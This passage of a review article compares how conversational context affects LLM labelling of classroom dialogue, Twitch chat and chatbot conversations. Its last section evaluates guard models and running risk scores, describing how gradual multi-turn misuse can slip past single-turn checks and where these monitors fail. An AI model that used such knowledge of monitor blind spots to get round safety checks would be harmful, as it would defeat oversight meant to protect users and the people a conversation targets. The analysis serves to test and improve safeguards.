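This is a pity, because eliciting is probably the code that needs links least. "What do you think?" is a request for a response whoever it is addressed to, but building on an idea requires an earlier idea. People couldn't reliably apply the codes for which links should matter most.

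GPT-4.1 coded the transcripts either all at once or in ten-utterance windows, labelling only the last utterance in each window. The figures are kappa values for agreement between GPT-4.1 and the human codes for eliciting.

| Input | No links | Links made by GPT-4.1 | Links made by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole transcript | 0.05 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Ten-utterance window | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.62 |

Cutting the transcript down to ten lines, with no links, raised kappa by 0.55, almost as much as the 0.58 gained by adding links to the whole transcript. Adding links to the ten-line window raised kappa by only another 0.02 to 0.04, while scores varied between transcripts with a standard deviation of about 0.15. Most links span only a line or two, so the window nearly always contained the linked utterance.

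The score of 0.05 seems more likely to come from GPT-4.1 losing track of which line it was labelling than from failing to recognise requests for a response, which isn't hard. The model was right 68% of the time, while a program that never used the code would have been right 71% of the time. With the whole transcript, it had to return about 200 labels in one answer, each with the right line number, whereas with the window it returned one label at a time. The two conditions therefore differ in batch size as well as in context.

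The links may have solved the same problem by reminding the model where it was in the transcript, since each link is the line number of an earlier utterance. Also, only the prompt for the linked transcript warned about Oscar's delays. Links made by people helped no more than the model's own, although about a third of the model's were wrong. If GPT-4.1 had been using the links to work out who was answering whom, the correct ones should have helped more. Adding random links to the whole transcript would test this. If kappa stayed near 0.6, the benefit would have little to do with the structure of the conversation.

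A short window of conversation doesn't guarantee a good result, however. Ravi and colleagues also tried two prompts adapted from other studies, both with short windows, and got kappas of 0.50 and 0.00. The wording of the instructions, or of the required output, evidently made more difference than the links did.

On this evidence, the amount of text matters less than whether the input identifies the line to label and the nearby lines that bear on it. Explicit links can do this, but for group talk a window of ten lines is simpler and did nearly as well. Links would help more in conversations where replies often come 20 or 30 lines after the message they answer.

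### Checking each code against the next one

Another approach is to code the utterances first and then look for codes that don't fit together. Na and Feng (2025), in *LLM-Assisted Automated Deductive Coding of Dialogue Data*, did this with discussions in which groups of three students answered questions about education theories. ("Deductive" means the codes exist before the coding starts.) Each utterance has an act code for what the speaker does, such as ask, answer or disagree, and an event code for the activity it belongs to, such as planning or developing a solution.

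The researchers first had GPT-4o rewrite unclear utterances using the rest of the discussion. One student said only "validate", which became "I think validation is about applying". The rewritten line is easier to code, but it includes words the student didn't say, and a wrong guess would affect every later step.

Three models coded each utterance five times, and the most frequent answer became its code. They did well on acts, with a kappa of 0.89, but less well on events, at 0.64. All three had the entire discussion in their prompts, so missing text didn't cause the lower kappa on events.

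The last step uses the reliable codes to correct the unreliable ones. A question and its answer should belong to the same event, and so should a statement and the agreement, disagreement or elaboration that follows it. GPT-4o goes through the transcript comparing each utterance with the next. If it finds, for example, a question coded as planning followed by an answer coded as developing a solution, it rereads the discussion, decides which event is right and changes the other code. It then starts again from the top and repeats until no codes change.

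| | Kappa before the check | Kappa after the check |
|---|---|---|
| Acts | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Events | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| Both codes together | 0.64 | 0.81 |

The check changed 17% of the codes, and accuracy on events rose from 70.6% to 86.1%, so nearly all of the changes to events must have been improvements. Agreement on events was about as high on a separate test set, with kappas of 0.80 and 0.84 with the two human coders. The accuracy figures may come from a small sample, though. Na and Feng set aside 30% of their 5,676 utterances, about 1,700, for this stage, but every accuracy they report for acts and events is a multiple of 1/245. That suggests they scored only about 245 utterances, which would give the 86.1% accuracy a margin of error of roughly 4 points.

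It also isn't clear how much of the gain came from comparing neighbours. The check gave GPT-4o a second look at the codes, which might have caught some of the mistakes without any rule about questions and answers. Events also tend to last for several utterances, so replacing an isolated odd code with the code on either side might have achieved much of the same gain. Testing either possibility would take little work.

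This method explicitly relies on the order of labels, whereas the classifiers for rumour threads may have picked it up by accident. As a result, it can erase real exceptions. If a student answers a question about the theory by proposing how to divide up the work, the activity has changed, but the check will give both messages the same code. A few such errors hardly matter to a teacher who wants to know how long a group spent planning, but they matter much more to a researcher counting how often groups switch activities, because the check removes those switches.

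## Labelling live-stream chat with a message window and a streamer profile

In live-stream chat, hundreds of viewers can write at once, and nothing records which message answers which. The streamer usually replies aloud, so half of the exchange is missing from the text. A viewer who types "classic" may be expressing approval, repeating a joke that the regulars share, or mocking the streamer for making the same mistake again.

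*CaBSALLM* (Abolhasani, Mousavi and Hu, 2026) is a study of parasocial interaction, the one-sided familiarity that audiences show towards performers who don't know them. The data are 2,520 messages to seven streamers on Twitch, a live-streaming platform. Eight labels record whether a message addresses the streamer, expresses attachment, reveals something about the writer, seeks a reply, joins in a community ritual, concerns a payment, tells the streamer what to do ("backseating") or contains emotes, small pictures used like emoji. A ninth label records tone, positive or negative.

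Some of these labels hardly need context. Emotes are visible in the message, and Twitch tags subscription notices, which the model must always label as payments under the prompt's rules. An average over all nine labels will therefore understate any benefit of context for the other labels.

### Using disagreement to find difficult labels

To find out where a model had trouble, Abolhasani and colleagues had GPT-4.1 label each message several times, with a setting that lets its answers vary. They measured disagreement on each label by normalised entropy:

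$$H = -\frac{\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)}{\log |V|}$$

Here p(v) is the share of answers that chose value v, and |V| is the number of different values chosen. A five-to-five split gives 1 and a nine-to-one split gives 0.47. Unanimous answers count as 0. A message's uncertainty score was its highest entropy on any of five labels: direct address, attachment, self-disclosure, reply-seeking and tone. Invalid or contradictory answers raised the score, and the messages with the highest scores went to human reviewers.

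This produced 405 borderline messages. The repeated answers disagreed about attachment in 36.5% of them, direct address in 25.9%, tone in 24.4%, reply-seeking in 19.8% and self-disclosure in 17.0%. For each of the other four labels, they disagreed in no more than 11.4%. The researchers concluded that the model lacked the context to tell whom a message addressed and what its writer wanted.

The way messages were selected partly explains this result, because the five labels with the most disagreement are the same five that determined which messages counted as borderline. Disagreement can also come from a vague definition, such as one that doesn't specify how warm a message must be to express attachment. Repeating the labelling with context in the prompt would show whether disagreement falls.

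A model can also be consistently wrong. Its answers for the "community ritual" label disagreed with each other on only 6.2% of the borderline messages, yet every method in the study scored worst on that label.

Moon, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Norm Violations in Live-Stream Chat*, measured the need for context more directly. Their annotators read 4,583 Twitch messages that had led moderators to act, and said which rule each one broke. They judged each message alone, then with up to two minutes of earlier chat, and finally with the video as well. They could identify no violation in 33% of the messages seen alone, 8.5% with the chat, and 7.5% with the video as well. All three annotators agreed on at least one rule for 54% of the messages seen alone and 75% with the chat.

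Knowledge of the streamer mattered less often. The annotators said that 296 messages required outside knowledge. Of these, 183, or about 4% of all messages, required knowledge of the streamer. But the annotators all spent at least ten hours a week on live-streaming platforms, so they may not have noticed how much they already knew.

### Building the prompt

The pipeline in *CaBSALLM* starts with a profile of the streamer. A language model searches the web once and fills in the streamer's name, nicknames, friends, interests, controversies and a few other fields, along with a summary of up to 500 characters. It leaves uncertain fields blank. The pipeline uses the same profile for every message in a streamer's chat, whereas Gemini wrote background notes for individual tweets.

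Next, the pipeline puts consecutive messages in one prompt with the profile, the label definitions and a few worked examples. The second layer of context is the current topic and who is talking to whom, and the prompt tells the model to scan the whole batch for it before labelling anything. If a message's addressee is still unclear from both layers, the model should leave the label blank.

From the profile, a model can learn that "Mousie" is a nickname for the streamer Ironmouse. The profile is less likely to help with a joke that started last night, and it has no field for emotes. In *ToxiTwitch*, Ansari, Martin and Mashhadi (2026) found that the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 could correctly explain 93 of 100 emotes available across Twitch. But it could describe only 145 of the 736 emotes belonging to HasanAbi's channel, whose chat is also in the nine-label study. Over 80% of the emotes in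 their sample of that chat were the channel's own.

A written background may be enough for broader categories. In *My Favorite Streamer is an LLM* (2025), GPT-4.1-mini was given such a background and sorted messages one at a time into categories such as support, questions and simple reactions. Its kappa with a human coder was between 0.80 and 0.85 for three streamers, but these figures don't show how much the background contributed.

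The batch also serves as the message window, so its size determines how much chat the model can use. The amount of earlier chat available for a message depends on its position, from none for the first message to the rest of the batch for the last. For every message except the last, the model can also use later messages in the batch.

The window can also cover a fixed length of time. *Toxicity in Twitch Chats* (Fuchs, Rupp and colleagues, 2026) used Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, to label about 20 million messages, each with the preceding ten seconds of chat. The streams in that study averaged about two messages every ten seconds, while the busier streams in Moon and colleagues' data averaged about 53. A time window can therefore supply almost no text in one channel and too much in another. Phi-4 agreed with people about as well as they agreed with one another (kappas of 0.53 and 0.55),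 but the model and the people all saw the window, so this doesn't show what the window added.

### Adjusting the batch size

Larger batches use fewer tokens overall because the instructions and profile appear once per batch. They also increase the risk that the model omits labels (as in the nursing experiment), reaches its length limit or returns output that a program can't read.

Abolhasani and colleagues use a controller that adjusts the batch size, a method borrowed from congestion control in computer networks. After ten warm-up batches of 20 messages, the controller chooses a starting size based on the typical message length. It then raises the size by one after each successful batch. After a failure, it multiplies the size by 0.7, rounds down, and doesn't raise the size for the next three successful batches. It also cuts the size when the output reaches 90% of its limit, even if the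 labels are usable.

Suppose that the size is 20 after the warm-up and the fourth batch fails:

| Messages | Batch size | Output | Next size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | 20 | Usable | 21 |
| 21–41 | 21 | Usable | 22 |
| 42–63 | 22 | Usable | 23 |
| 64–86 | 23 | Unreadable | 16 |
| 64–79 | 16 | Usable | 16 |
| 80–95 | 16 | Usable | 16 |
| 96–111 | 16 | Usable | 16 |
| 112–127 | 16 | Usable | 17 |

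Returning to a size of 23 takes ten successful batches. The controller also keeps a running average of recent trouble. A single failure raises this average to about 0.08, below the limit of 0.10, so the size can grow again after the pause. If several failures push the average over the limit, the controller may cut the size again even after successful batches.

The controller never checks whether the labels are right, because it has no gold labels for a new stream. It can also change a message's context for purely technical reasons. In the failed batch, message 80 had 16 messages before it. After the cut, message 80 is the first in a new batch and has none before it.

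The settings allow up to 60 messages per batch, but the output limit would usually stop the controller much earlier. At the reported average of 117 output tokens per message, a batch of 31 exceeds 90% of the 4,000-token limit. The input counts suggest that real batches were smaller still. Input averaged 558 tokens per message in fixed batches of 5 and 80 in fixed batches of 70, which implies about 2,570 tokens of shared text per batch plus 43 for each message. The adaptive average of 193 input tokens per message therefore corresponds to batches of about 17 messages.

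### Accuracy, cost and speed

The table shows F1 averaged over the nine labels. All the methods use GPT-5.1 except the fine-tuned model, which is GPT-4.1.

| Method | Mean F1 | Cost per 1,000 messages | Seconds per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompts, one message, no context | 0.744–0.786 | $2.00–2.89 | 2.1–2.9 |
| Detailed rules, one message, no context | 0.849 | $1.88 | 3.0 |
| Context, batches of 5 | 0.861 | $1.45 | 1.8 |
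| Context, adaptive batches | 0.866 | $1.27 | 1.3 |
| Context, batches of 70 | 0.848 | $0.92 | 0.8 |
| Examples with written reasons | 0.867 | $8.23 | 12.0 |
| Fine-tuned, one message, no context | 0.871 | $6.05 | 1.6 |

The strongest competing prompting method has the model explain the labels on some examples, then includes those examples and explanations in the prompt. It matches the adaptive pipeline's F1 but costs more than six times as much.

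The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the 405 borderline messages and tested it on the other 2,115, so the fine-tuned model's score isn't directly comparable with the rest. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 scored 0.853 on the same 2,115 messages. Fine-tuning therefore added 0.018 without any context, about the same as the 0.017 that GPT-5.1 gained from context and adaptive batches together. Both gains are much smaller than the 0.063 from replacing the best simple prompt with detailed rules.

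Abolhasani and colleagues credit the controller with much of the saving in cost and time over single messages with detailed rules, but fixed batches of five achieve about 70% of both savings. Neither a batch size of 5 nor one of 70 is close to the controller's apparent average of 17, so a fixed batch of 15 or 20 would be a better comparison. The controller's lead over batches of five also depends on the community ritual label. Without that label, batches of five would be slightly ahead (0.898 against 0.897).

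The cost of the single-message prompt isn't stable either. When the researchers ran it again on the 2,115 messages, it cost $0.90 per 1,000 messages, less than the adaptive pipeline. Output had fallen from 150 tokens per message to 56, so the settings had probably changed. F1 also fell from 0.849 to 0.837, and a baseline that varies by 0.012 between runs is unreliable for measuring a gain of 0.017. On direct address, the second run made about 239 errors on those 2,115 messages, compared with 179 for the first run on all 2,520.

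### Separating context from batching

The profile, message window, batch size and parts of the prompt all changed between single-message labelling and the full pipeline, so the overall gain can't be attributed to context. The F1 scores for each label better indicate where context may have helped.

| Label | GPT-4.1, one message, no context | GPT-5.1, one message, no context | GPT-5.1, context and adaptive batches |
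|---|---|---|---|
| Community ritual | 0.626 | 0.515 | 0.611 |
| Backseating | 0.731 | 0.747 | 0.784 |
| Tone | 0.955 | 0.961 | 0.980 |
| Direct address | 0.934 | 0.951 | 0.962 |
| Payment | 0.998 | 0.993 | 0.996 |
| Self-disclosure | 0.804 | 0.844 | 0.844 |
| Reply-seeking | 0.836 | 0.853 | 0.848 |
| Attachment | 0.816 | 0.839 | 0.832 |
| Emotes | 0.927 | 0.939 | 0.929 |

Two thirds of GPT-5.1's net gain comes from the community ritual label, probably because a ritual often consists of many viewers posting the same thing, which a model can only notice when it sees their messages together. But GPT-4.1 did slightly better on this label without context, so GPT-5.1 may just have applied the definition too strictly when it labelled messages one at a time.

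The repeated answers were a poor guide to where the pipeline would help. Attachment had the most disagreement, yet its F1 fell slightly, while community ritual had very little disagreement and gained the most. (The repeated answers came from GPT-4.1, so the comparison isn't exact.)

The best evidence for context is on tone, where the F1 scores understate a large change. Since 92.4% of messages are positive, a program that labelled everything positive would have an F1 of 0.960. With the full pipeline, GPT-5.1's errors on tone fell from about 178 to 93. It mislabelled about 49 positive messages as hostile, down from 156, but missed about 44 of the 191 hostile messages, up from 22. The model became more lenient, as people did when they read the context of abusive tweets. Context may not be the only cause, though, since the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 was nearly as accurate on its smaller test set (95.6%,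 against 96.3% for GPT-5.1).

In one corrected example from the appendix that fits this pattern, a viewer wrote "I'm mad that emiru has to carry those apes", which complains about the streamer Emiru's teammates and sympathises with her. With the single-message prompt, the model labelled it negative, and the full pipeline corrected the label. In another example, "How are you lately?", the pipeline correctly identified "you" as the streamer. But 72% of messages address the streamer, so that is a good guess even without context.

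A third example, "gonna sub with prime in 2 days", counts as self-disclosure, which seems to depend more on the label's definition than on the surrounding chat. The appendix shows only cases that the pipeline corrected, including one on reply-seeking, even though the pipeline's overall F1 on that label was slightly lower.

Batching can change labels even when the other messages aren't part of the same conversation. Abolhasani, Firoozfar and colleagues (2026), in *From Parasocial Scripts to Dyadic Persistence in Autonomous AI-Agent Communities*, labelled 4,434 posts from Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, using two methods. Both used the same text from each post and its comments, but one grouped posts from similar communities and threads in the same prompt. The methods agreed on whether a post's thread contained any parasocial language for only 71.4% of posts (a kappa of 0.43). On 200 posts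 labelled by an expert, grouping raised accuracy from 70% to 86.5%. The grouped method had flagged half of these posts, which the researchers selected using its labels. This probably didn't favour the grouped method much, because it flagged 51% of posts overall.

The same effect could explain some of the gain on Twitch. One way to test this is to replace the neighbouring messages with others from the same streamer's chat on a different day. Removing only the profile would show what the web search adds.

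Moon and colleagues tested different kinds of context separately, using a fine-tuned RoBERTa. Its F1 at telling moderated messages from others was 0.70 with the message alone, 0.91 with the five messages before it, and 0.95 with the first five messages of the two-minute log. The chat averages 316 messages a minute, so those first five may be hundreds of messages away from the target.

The researchers suggest that the real offence often happened well before the user's last message. That is possible, but messages that far back can hardly clarify what the last one means. The model may instead have learned to recognise chats where trouble had already started, or some difference in how the researchers collected the two kinds of example. When the model had to identify the type of violation, adding the five preceding messages raised F1 on harassment from 0.52 to 0.61 but lowered it on discrimination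 from 0.11 to 0.04.

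## Guard models that judge a chatbot turn or a whole conversation

A guard model classifies messages to or from a chatbot as safe or unsafe. Chatbot conversations are more orderly than live-stream chat because two parties take turns and each answer follows its question. But they can run for dozens of turns, and the guard model usually has to produce a label while the user waits.

Some guards read only the user's latest message, so they can block a request before the chatbot answers it. Others read the question and its answer, so they can catch a harmful answer to a harmless question. Others read the full transcript, and the gold label may describe either the latest turn or the whole conversation. These labels can differ when a conversation was heading toward something dangerous but has since moved to a harmless topic.

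A guard model that reads only the latest message can't distinguish between two conversations that end with the same message, even if one is harmless and the other is not. "How can I find out when she gets home from work?" is an ordinary question from somebody planning a surprise party, but it is worrying if the user said three turns earlier that the woman is a former partner who has told him to stay away. Context can also show that a message is harmless. "How do I kill the children without killing the parent?" is alarming alone, but not in a conversation about a computer program that starts other programs, which programmers call its children.

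### A risk score that carries over from turn to turn

Reading the whole transcript again after every turn gets expensive. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, propose a running risk score instead. A program updates the score after each turn and triggers a warning or a stricter check once it crosses a threshold. The simplest version adds up three signals with fixed weights:

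$$R_t = 0.35\,\frac{D_t}{2} + 0.45\,I_t + 0.20\,\sigma(\kappa G_t)$$

D_t is drift, the distance from 0 to 2 between the embedding of the user's opening request and the embedding of a summary of the conversation so far. I_t runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the chatbot has disclosed about particular people, organisations and places, with more weight on sensitive facts and on nearly complete profiles. G_t measures whether the chatbot has been refusing less often over the last few turns. The function σ turns that trend into a number between 0 and 1, with 0.5 for no change, and κ controls how steeply that number changes with the trend.

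For example, a conversation with a drift of 0.4, a disclosure index of 0.1 and no change in refusals scores 0.07 + 0.045 + 0.10, or about 0.22. If drift then rises to 0.8, disclosure to 0.5 and the refusal term to 0.7, the score becomes 0.14 + 0.225 + 0.14, or about 0.51, which is above the default warning threshold of 0.45.

A second version learns how to combine the signals. It is a small recurrent network with about 52,000 parameters, which keeps a running memory much as the branch LSTM did for rumour threads:

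$$h_t = \text{GRU}(x_t, h_{t-1}), \qquad p_t = \sigma(w^\top h_t + b)$$

Here h_t is the memory after turn t and p_t is the estimated probability that the conversation is unsafe. The input x_t is a set of eight numbers that describe the turn, not its text. They include the three signals, the length of the answer and a score from any guard that already checks single turns. In training, every turn gets the label of the whole conversation, but later turns are given more weight because an opening turn usually contains little evidence either way.

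### How well the running score works

Mishra and colleagues tested these scores on synthetic eight-turn conversations. Half contain one of three kinds of gradual misuse, such as collecting private details about one person, and the rest cover similar topics harmlessly. The researchers generated the conversations from 75 templates, then built a second set in which GPT-4o-mini had reworded each template eight ways.

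The false alarm rate in the table is the share of harmless conversations flagged when the threshold is set to catch 90% of the harmful conversations in a separate validation set. Each test set has 240 conversations. The "type-blind" network had extra training to stop it from relying on clues about the type of misuse.

| Method | AUC, original wording | False alarms | AUC, reworded | False alarms |
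|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest drift at any turn | 0.553 | 66.7% | 0.616 | 70.8% |
| Running score, fixed weights | 0.598 | 66.7% | 0.569 | 72.5% |
| Running score, learned | 0.993 | 0.8% | 0.829 | 42.5% |
| Running score, learned, type-blind | 0.919 | 29.2% | 0.919 | 17.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini, full transcript | 1.000 | 0% | 1.000 | 0% |

The learned score looked almost perfect on the original wording, but when the wording changed, its false alarms rose from 1 to 51 of the 120 harmless conversations. It had partly learned to recognise the templates. The type-blind network was less affected by the change but did poorly on kinds of misuse missing from its training data. In an expanded set with five kinds, networks trained on four had an average AUC of 0.647 on the fifth. For one kind, the AUC was 0.259, meaning the network usually ranked harmless conversations as riskier than the misuse.

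The full-transcript judge's perfect scores call for the same caution, because they also come from synthetic conversations. Two guard models that read the full transcript came close to perfect on the expanded set, with AUCs of 0.996 for Llama Guard 3 (1 billion parameters) and 0.992 for Qwen3Guard (0.6 billion). Scores this high suggest that the harmful conversations were easy to recognise for any model that could read them in full.

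The experiment also lacks the most important comparison, a guard model run on one turn at a time. The researchers justify a running score by arguing that each turn looks harmless alone, but a guard that read only single turns might have caught many of these conversations. The closest measure in the table, the largest drift, already uses some history because it compares each turn with the opening request.

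### The same scores on other conversations

To test the scores outside the synthetic data, Mishra and colleagues used 750 harmful conversations that they describe as human-written and 222 harmless ones from ShareGPT, a collection of people's chats with ChatGPT. All the conversations had three user turns.

| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, full transcript | 0.997 |
| Running score, learned, type-blind | 0.929 |
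| Running score, learned | 0.919 |
| Llama Guard 3, full transcript | 0.695 |
| Largest drift at any turn | 0.616 |
| Running score, fixed weights | 0.063 |

Llama Guard 3 scored 0.996 on the synthetic conversations but 0.695 on this test, so the synthetic results were a poor guide to performance here. Qwen3Guard did much better, but the harmful and harmless conversations came from different collections, so a model could separate them partly by style.

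The fixed-weight score almost always ranked the harmless chats as riskier than the harmful ones. Counting names is a more likely cause than topic drift. In the synthetic data, harmless conversations about Marie Curie and Alan Turing scored higher on disclosure than harmful ones about invented people, because the software recognised more names in them. The researchers blamed drift in a similar test, because ordinary chats change topic a lot. That explanation doesn't fit well here, since drift alone scored 0.616.

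An AUC of 0.919 also hides a practical problem, which is where to set the threshold. At the threshold chosen on synthetic data, the learned score found only 20.7% of the harmful conversations, with false alarms on 1.8% of the harmless ones. With a threshold set on the new conversations themselves, it could find 90%, but false alarms rose to 16.2%. The type-blind version did slightly better, at 15.3%. (The paper gives both guard models a false alarm rate of 100% at the same detection rate. For Qwen3Guard that can't be right, because an AUC of 0.997 implies a rate of at most about 3%.)

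The threshold was just as fragile on a larger sample of 1,000 ShareGPT chats. The type-blind network flagged all of them at a threshold of 0.476 and none at 0.492, where it reportedly caught all the harmful synthetic conversations. A score is hard to rely on when raising the threshold by 0.016 cuts false alarms from 100% to 0%, particularly as the researchers chose the higher threshold using the same 1,000 chats. They also report that the lower threshold caught only 90% of the harmful conversations, which is impossible if both figures come from the same network and test set, because a higher threshold can't catch more. They had also removed chats with unsafe keywords from the sample, which excludes users like the novelist asking about poison, who are likely to set off false alarms.

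The main advantage of scoring every turn is early detection. On the original synthetic conversations, the learned score crossed its threshold with 1.83 turns left on average, or soon after the sixth of eight turns. The type-blind version crossed with 3.65 turns left, but it also raised far more false alarms on that set. Elsewhere, the paper defines time to detection by the turn at which the harmful pattern begins. The reported averages don't show whether the alarms came before or after the chatbot had given a harmful answer. Full-transcript judges have no detection time in these results because the researchers ran them only once, at the end. Running a judge after every turn would give one, but it would take more computation.

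### Are conversations easier to judge than single requests?

Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *POLY-GUARD* that most guards do better on conversations than on single statements or instructions. They tested 19 guards on more than 100,000 synthetic examples based on published safety policies, and compared the two formats in software and cybersecurity. Of the 14 guards left after excluding five with an F1 below 0.1, 12 scored higher on conversations in software and 13 in cybersecurity. The average improvement in F1 was over 5%.

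They attribute the improvement to the context in the conversations, but the two formats may not be equally hard. For the insecure-code examples, a language model wrote an instruction and code with a security flaw, and the instruction had to give no hint of the flaw. A guard that reads only the instruction therefore has almost no evidence of the flaw. If the conversation adds the code, the input contains that evidence, and any competent guard should improve.

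The finance and law examples have a different problem. Each "conversation" is a request plus an answer from OpenAI's o4-mini, and Kang and colleagues kept only those in which o4-mini didn't refuse. This probably removed the most obviously harmful requests, which would make the conversations harder to classify than the single requests. But the answers also add new evidence, which would make the conversations easier to classify.

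Some of the gain could also come from guards simply flagging more often. No guard found more than 56% of the unsafe software examples overall, and half of the dataset is unsafe. When a guard misses that much, almost anything that makes it flag more will raise its F1, even if it is only responding to the length of the text. A fair test would score each guard on the same conversations, both in full and cut down to the user's last message. Without that test, the finding is decent evidence for giving a guard the answer along with the question, but weaker evidence for giving it a long history.

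### Training one guard for several formats

Some failures on long inputs may come from an unfamiliar format rather than the history itself. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite each of 1,000 safety cases in several formats, including a conversation and a log of an AI agent using tools. They then fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on all the formats. Besides training the model on labels as usual, they rewarded it for representing different versions of the same case similarly, and penalised it when its confidence didn't match its reliability across those versions.

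They tested the trained model on three collections with formats or rules it had not trained on. The last column gives the expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

| Test | Original guard, F1 | Trained on labels only, F1 | Full method, F1 | Calibration error, original → full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATBench (agent logs) | 9.8 | 46.7 | 66.4 | 49.2 → 7.9 |
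| PolicyGuardBench (agent logs with a policy) | 4.3 | 55.0 | 64.8 | 41.4 → 10.0 |
| DynaBench (interactions with a policy) | 56.7 | 65.5 | 74.9 | 39.5 → 5.9 |

Ordinary training on the new formats produced about 70% of the average gain in F1. The full method lowered F1 on the guard's original task, classifying prompts and responses, by an average of only 0.35 points. The F1 scores are less impressive than the gains, because a guard that flags everything scores 66.7 on a test where half the examples are unsafe. The drop in calibration error is more useful, because a system can then rely on the guard's confidence to select cases for closer review.

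The study provides less evidence about long chats. When Pham and colleagues removed the conversations from the training data, F1 fell by no more than 0.34 points on any of the three tests, whereas removing the agent logs lowered it by up to 4.3 points. The training conversations were also short, averaging 275 tokens.

### Harmful sentences in long text

A guard that reads the full transcript has to find the harmful part in a lot of harmless text. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, tested how well three small open-weight models do this. They first gave the models single sentences from collections of hate speech, offensive language and toxic comments. Recall was high, especially for explicit harm, where the wording itself shows that the sentence is harmful.

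| Sentences shown alone, recall | Llama 3, 8B | Qwen2.5, 7B | Mistral, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, explicit | 95.9% | 88.5% | 97.7% |
| Hate speech, implicit | 87.7% | 68.6% | 88.6% |
| Offensive, explicit | 94.0% | 86.6% | 90.5% |
| Offensive, implicit | 80.6% | 59.1% | 72.4% |
| Toxic, explicit | 99.5% | 98.2% | 98.8% |
| Toxic, implicit | 96.6% | 87.9% | 95.1% |

The models reached this recall partly by flagging too many sentences. In the full toxic-comment collection, 11% of the sentences are toxic, but Llama 3 flagged 37%, and only 28% of those were toxic.

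The researchers then mixed harmful and harmless sentences at random into numbered lists of 600 to 6,000 tokens and asked for the list numbers of the harmful ones. Recall was lower than for the same sentences shown alone, and it fell as the lists got longer. Adding harmless sentences to a fixed number of harmful ones lowered both recall and precision. Recall was better when a larger share of the list was harmful, up to one half, the largest share tested. The best balance across harmful and harmless sentences came when about a quarter of the list was harmful.

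The models found harmful sentences most reliably in the first third of the list and least reliably in the last third, although Mistral did slightly better in the middle on two of the three collections. Explicit harm remained easier to find than implicit harm.

Long lists did bring the share of sentences that the models flagged closer to the true share of harmful sentences, but the models often flagged the wrong ones. In short lists, precision could be higher than for single sentences.

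Unlike messages in a conversation, the sentences in these lists are unrelated, so the surrounding text can distract a model but can't help it, and the results measure only how much context lowers performance. Some of that drop may come from having to return many line numbers in one answer, which also lowered quality in large batches of nursing talk. A guard that gives one verdict per conversation avoids this problem, and it needs to find only one of several harmful messages to be right. But a long chat with a single harmful message near the end combines the conditions in which Ghorbanpour and Fraser found recall to be worst, and a guard that checks each new message against the full history always has its target at the end. Marking the target clearly, or placing it before the history, might help.

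### Full history, a running score or a summary

A guard that rereads the full history after each turn has all the evidence, but the number of tokens it processes grows quickly. In a conversation of 40 turns with 200 tokens each, it would process 164,000 tokens, compared with 8,000 if it read each turn once. Reusing stored computation can avoid some of this work. Reading the transcript only at the end also takes 8,000 tokens, but by then the user already has the answers. Price may be a smaller obstacle than delay. Mishra and colleagues rule out GPT-4o-mini for large deployments partly because of cost, but at their figure of $0.0003 per conversation, a million conversations cost about $300. The delay of one to three seconds before every answer is harder to accept.

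In an eight-turn conversation, keeping a running score was only slightly faster than rereading the whole transcript. The learned network takes a fraction of a millisecond, but computing the signals it needs takes 73 milliseconds per turn. Llama Guard 3 read the entire transcript in 84 milliseconds. In a conversation of 128 turns, the signals take 1.7 seconds per turn because the program recomputes them from the beginning each time. Keeping only the riskiest and most recent names would limit the computation, but the score could then miss a person who comes up at turn 5 and again at turn 45.

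Checking every turn also gives a harmless conversation more chances to set off an alarm. If each check had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a third of harmless 40-turn conversations would set off at least one. Real checks within a conversation are correlated, so the figure would be lower, but the false alarm rate per turn can still be much lower than the rate per conversation. Harmful conversations are also rare. If one in 1,000 is harmful, and a running score catches 90% of them with false alarms on 15.3% of the rest, only about one alarm in 170 will be correct. Such a score can be used to choose which conversations get a closer look, but it shouldn't block users by itself.

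A written summary keeps the input short. With a 300-token summary, the guard would read 500 tokens per turn, or 20,000 over the same 40 turns. Another model has to update the summary each turn, which adds computation and delay. The greater risk is that the summary leaves out an important detail. If it recorded that "the user asked for relationship advice" but not that the former partner wants no contact, the question about when she gets home would look ordinary again. A summary could also cause a false alarm if it recorded that the user "asked about killing children" without mentioning the computer program. None of these studies compares a guard that reads a summary with one that reads the full history.

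These methods can also be combined: a fast guard handles most turns and passes uncertain cases to a slower one that reads the whole conversation. Pham and colleagues tested the first half of this setup. Their calibrated guard was confident enough to decide 73% to 78% of the cases in the three unfamiliar collections, compared with 34% to 42% without the calibration training. On the agent logs, its F1 was 75.0 on the cases it decided and 66.4 on all cases.

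If the faster guard processes only the latest message, its confidence is a poor basis for deciding when to call the slower guard. It may label a question about when somebody gets home from work harmless with high confidence, and then the slower guard never receives the conversation that shows otherwise. The faster guard therefore needs some history, such as a running score or the last few turns. The system should also send a random sample of apparently safe conversations for a full reading to find harmful ones it has missed.
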